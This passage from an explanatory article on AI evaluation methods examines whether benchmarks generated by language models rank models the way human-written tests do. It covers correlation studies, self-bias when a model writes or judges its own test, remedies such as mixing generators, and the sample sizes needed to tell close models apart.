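Without model D, both correlations fall to 0.50, although the other three models' scores are unchanged. Adding one very weak model to a comparison is therefore an easy way to get a high correlation.

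### The perfect score on MMLU

Shashidhar and colleagues ran eight models from 2023 and 2024 on seven MMLU subjects and on the versions that YourBench had built from Wikipedia. They reported a rank correlation of 1.00 and a score correlation of 0.96 between the models' averages. (Their main text mentions seven averages, but their results table lists eight models.) These are the averages over the seven subjects:

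| Model | Human-written MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The order is indeed the same. (The averages printed in the paper don't all match its rows, and would give 0.93.)

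The correlations are much lower if each of the 56 pairs of model and subject counts as a separate point: 0.38 for scores and 0.30 for ranks. This is mostly because the subjects changed difficulty. The models averaged 83% on the original social science questions and 48% on the generated ones, while virology went from 51% to 58%. Within any single subject, the rank correlation is between about 0.8 and 0.98, so the low figures don't show that the generated sets rank models badly. But scores shouldn't be compared across subjects, since the models did better on virology than on social science in the generated sets and worse in the original test.

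The perfect order of the averages is partly luck, though. Llama 3 70B, Qwen1 72B and Qwen2.5 7B are about half a point apart on the generated version, and each average has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about one point, so another batch of questions could easily have reordered them.

On the human-written test, those three models are nearly six points apart. Llama 3 70B beats Qwen2.5 7B in all seven subjects on that test, by 3.6 to 8.2 points, but in only four on the generated questions. The generated version separates Llama 2 7B from the other models but hardly separates a good small model from a good large one.

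The human-written test may be wrong about this, because MMLU had been public for years and a large model may have memorised more of it than a smaller one.

### Twelve datasets and thirteen models

Majurski and Matuszek took 100 random passages from each of 12 question sets, generated new questions from them, and ran 13 models on both. When they pooled new questions from five generators, the models' results on the original and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.91 and a score correlation of 0.74.

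The rank correlation compares each model's average over all 12 datasets, while the score correlation has a separate point for each model on each dataset. Averaging hides variation in individual datasets, as it did on MMLU. With only 13 models, the 0.91 is also compatible with a true value from roughly 0.7 to 0.97.

The choice of generator made a large difference:

| Generator | Ranks, multiple choice | Scores, multiple choice | Ranks, open-ended | Scores, open-ended |
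|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of five models | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Of the 13 generators, GPT-4.1 was probably the strongest model on most tasks, but its questions agreed with the human-written ones less well than Llama 4 Maverick's, so a builder can't pick a generator by reputation. Quoting the best row as the expected result would also be a mistake, because the best of 13 generators on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next.

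Llama 4 Maverick had also altered the human-written sets, rewriting the questions to make sense without their passages and writing the wrong options for all but one dataset. This might have made the rankings from its own questions agree more closely with those from the human-written sets, though rewriting with two other models gave nearly the same results.

Most of these datasets test whether a model can find a fact in a passage. To test general knowledge, Majurski and Matuszek rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from free textbooks. Between the rebuilt and original sets, the rank correlation across models was 0.83 and the score correlation was 0.78. They read 120 of the generated questions and found 111 fully accurate.

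They also report a correlation of 0.911 for sets made from two academic papers. Unlike the 0.91 above, this figure compares one generated set with another, so it shows that the method gives consistent results but does not measure agreement with people.

### Valid questions that are too easy

Gill and colleagues reach a less encouraging conclusion. They used the filtered prompts described earlier to have GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA, which tests how models handle negative statements, and DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic. Both tests also contain edits, small changes to a passage or question that usually change the answer.

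Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students acted as test builders. Each saw a human-written and a generated version side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better met the specification. Together they judged 63 pairs of questions and 125 pairs of edits.

Gill and colleagues conclude that researchers generally preferred the generated edits, but the margins were small. The researchers chose the generated version more often in five of the six comparisons (two kinds of question and four kinds of edit), by 1 to 13 percentage points. In the sixth, on the DROP edits, they preferred the human version, 34% to 19%. Between a quarter and just over half of the choices in each comparison were ties. Each comparison had only 31 or 32 pairs, so a three-point gap amounts to one pair.

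The preference for generated items looks stronger when Gill and colleagues count only cases where both the researcher and one of the authors considered the generated item valid. But this filter removes bad generated items and keeps bad human ones, so it favours the generator. The fairer reading is that the researchers saw little difference in quality. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human ones.

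The models could tell the two apart more easily. For this part, the team kept only generated items that one author had judged valid. They then paid 59 people to answer them, and dropped any item on which fewer than two of three people agreed. Five models took both versions. The DROP scores below give partial credit for shared words, and "all four" is the share of CondaQA questions that a model got right for the original passage and all three edited ones:

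| Model | CondaQA, human / generated | All four, human / generated | DROP, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% / 79.7% | 39.5% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 84.1% | 37.2% / 47.7% | 61.7% / 84.8% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% / 83.1% | 41.9% / 52.3% | 74.3% / 90.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% / 81.4% | 51.2% / 36.4% | 50.5% / 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% / 76.3% | 39.5% / 38.6% | 57.9% / 75.8% |

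Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suspect that generated questions follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones.

The evidence about ranking is weaker than the evidence about difficulty. On DROP, the human-written and generated versions rank the five models in the same order. On CondaQA, the rank correlation between the two versions is about −0.3, and Llama goes from first to last on the "all four" measure. But judging by the percentages in that column, there were only 43 human-written and 44 generated questions, so Llama's fall is from 22 right answers to 16. With so few questions and five models of similar strength, chance alone could produce much of the difference in order.

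This result may differ from the perfect score on MMLU because the two studies compared different ranges of models. Shashidhar and colleagues compared models as far apart as Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 72B, while Gill and colleagues compared five that scored within about 11 points of each other on the human-written CondaQA questions.

### A comparison with a yardstick

We can't reasonably expect a correlation of 1.00 between a generated and a human-written set, because two human-written sets won't agree perfectly either. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, measured both kinds of agreement.

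SHELF is about library cataloguing and not question answering. Language models wrote 62,899 documents, each to order for a given subject, genre and audience, and the test is whether a method can recover the label. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models by how well they sorted documents into 21 subjects. He then ranked them again on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, and on real catalogue records from LCSHBench:

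| Sets compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generated documents and Gutenberg passages | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Generated documents and catalogue records | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Gutenberg passages and catalogue records | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The two human-written collections agreed with each other (0.96) more closely than either did with the generated one. The intervals overlap, so the difference isn't established, but 0.96 is a useful baseline for judging the other two figures.

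Bommarito decided in advance that a wider claim would require a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, in at least three of four versions of the subject task. All four versions met this rule. They still met it after he removed three weak models, though the lowest correlation was then 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

The scores themselves differed between generated and real documents. A simple classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on generated documents, and 0.51 when trained and tested on Gutenberg passages. One reason is that the generated documents contained the name of their own subject about three times as often as the real ones. Removing those words lowered the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

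SHELF also suggests that rank correlations based on few models can be unreliable. Bommarito compared model rankings on two SHELF tasks, subject and genre, and found a rank correlation of 0.45 after nine models had finished and 0.82 with all 24. The first nine were mostly small, cheap models.

### Do models do better on their own questions?

A generated set can favour the model that wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this self-bias. A model's score on its own set can't show it directly, because the set may simply be easy. They therefore divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same set, and do the same for a human-written set:

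$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{a_{own}}{\bar{a}_{own}} - \frac{a_{human}}{\bar{a}_{human}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\bar{a}$ is the average accuracy of the reference models. If a model gets 66% on its own set, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human-written set, where they also average 50%, its self-bias is 66/60 − 50/50 = 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

Seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on language understanding. Some models also did relatively badly on the sets generated by all the models. Yuan and colleagues traced this to training data that contained the human-written test, which had inflated those models' scores on it. So when generated and human-written sets rank models differently, the generated set isn't always the one that is wrong.

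To find where self-bias comes from, they changed one part of a test at a time:

- For style, the model reworded human-written questions, and the human answer keys stayed.
- For topic, the model wrote the questions, and o3-mini reworded and answered them as a stand-in for people.
- For wrong keys, the questions were human-written and the model supplied the answer keys.

Wrong answer keys mattered most, producing a bias of 0.092 on mathematics, compared with 0.025 for topic and 0.021 for style. The three overlap, so they add up to more than the total. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key will often repeat it when it takes the test, and the grader then marks the mistake correct.

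Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where the generator often judges the answers as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three translated every text, and the author of each text then judged the translations. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

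| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Self-bias here is a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means a bias in the model's own favour. Each model came first on its own test.

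Xu and colleagues then replaced the judges with an independent scoring program, so that only the choice of texts could favour a model. The bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude. Judging therefore accounts for most of Claude's bias but little of GPT's. A multiple-choice set avoids the bias from judging because a program grades it.

The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English. In Bemba and Aymara they tended to repeat themselves, and a model could translate its own repetitive text more easily than another model's. Choosing the 50 most varied of 200 texts reduced the bias from writing the texts. On sets built from English Wikipedia, repetitive language should matter less than wrong answer keys, though none of these studies tested this directly.

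### The wine test

Khudov found that Claude models showed the self-preference mentioned earlier, scoring 9 to 10 points higher on Claude's questions than on the rest. Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on Gemini's questions than on the rest, and OpenAI's models showed no clear difference.

The negative figure for Google doesn't mean that its models are at a disadvantage on their own questions. Khudov found that Gemini's questions were harder for every model, and a simple difference can't separate the two effects. Here is an invented example:

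| | Gemini's questions | Other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 70% | 78% | −8 points |
| Average of the other models | 68% | 76% | −8 points |

Google's model has a self-preference of −8, but the other models also score 8 lower on Google's questions. Subtracting the other models' difference from Google's gives zero, which is the better estimate of self-preference. For Claude, the same correction should leave most of the gap, because Claude's questions were easier only for Claude models.

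Self-preference isn't universal. Bommarito's SHELF tested four language models on documents written by various companies' models and found no consistent advantage for a model's own family. Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write their CondaQA questions, but it gained only 3 points on them, while GPT-4o gained 14.

### Mixing generators

The simplest remedy is to pool questions from several models. If each of $T$ generators writes an equal share, only $1/T$ of the questions can favour any one of them, so the bias should shrink to about $1/T$ of its original size. Yuan and colleagues found roughly this, with a self-bias of 0.031 when three generators contributed equally and 0.008 when seven did.

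They also tried three corrections to the questions themselves. Generators pooled their lists of topics, reworded each other's questions, and reconsidered their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. Finally, a program gave more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pooled test. On mathematics, the steps had these effects:

| Method | Self-bias | Score correlation with the human-written set |
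|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With the three corrections | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| With corrections and plain mixing | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| With corrections and weighted mixing | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Plain mixing accounted for most of the improvement. The full method uses about 30% more tokens. Of the three corrections, checking the answer keys helped the correlation most, and it would be worth doing even without that benefit.

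The weighting treats agreement with the majority as a sign of quality, so if most of the generators share a mistake, a generator that avoids it loses weight.

Mixing questions from several models is also fair only to those models. If Claude, GPT and Gemini each write a third of a test, each has a small advantage over a model that wrote none of it. In Khudov's mix, Claude wrote 19% of the wine questions, so a 9.5-point advantage on them adds about 1.8 points (0.19 × 9.5) to a Claude model's total. The four leading models in the test were within 3 points of each other. When comparing two models, a builder can avoid this problem by leaving out, for both, the questions that either model's family wrote.

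### Telling close competitors apart

Xu and colleagues found that Gemini, GPT and Claude all ranked three open-weight models in the same order, with little bias except GPT's towards one of those models. When Gemini, GPT and Claude ranked each other, each put itself first. Xu and colleagues advise using generated tests where the gap in quality is large. Majurski and Matuszek likewise write that their method is "not yet suitable for evaluating the absolute frontier of model capability".

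Showing that a set can do more than this takes a different kind of experiment:

| Design | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Correlation over models of very different strength | The set separates strong models from weak ones |
| Agreement between two generated sets | The method gives consistent results, which may be consistently wrong |
| Agreement on models that are close on a human-written set | The set can separate close competitors as that human-written set does |
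| The same, with a second human-written set for comparison | How much of the remaining disagreement is normal |
| The same, with several generators and without each model's own questions | The order doesn't depend on who wrote the questions |

The human-written questions should also be new to all the models, or memorised answers will distort the comparison. None of the work described here does all of this, and the comparisons with human-written questions include no model newer than 2025.

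The number of questions sets another limit. Suppose two models take the same test of $n$ questions, $u$ is the share that exactly one of them gets right, and $g$ is the gap between their scores. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{u - g^2}{n}}$$

and the gap needs to be about twice that to stand out from chance. If exactly one model is right on 15% of the questions, a 2-point gap needs at least 1,400 questions and a 1-point gap about 5,800. With the 3,266 wine questions, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points. That is smaller than the 1.8 points that Claude's own questions may add to its score, and more questions from the same mix of generators wouldn't remove that advantage.

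The human-written set used as the check also has a margin of error, about 4.4 points with 300 questions, so it can't confirm or refute a 2-point gap on the generated set.
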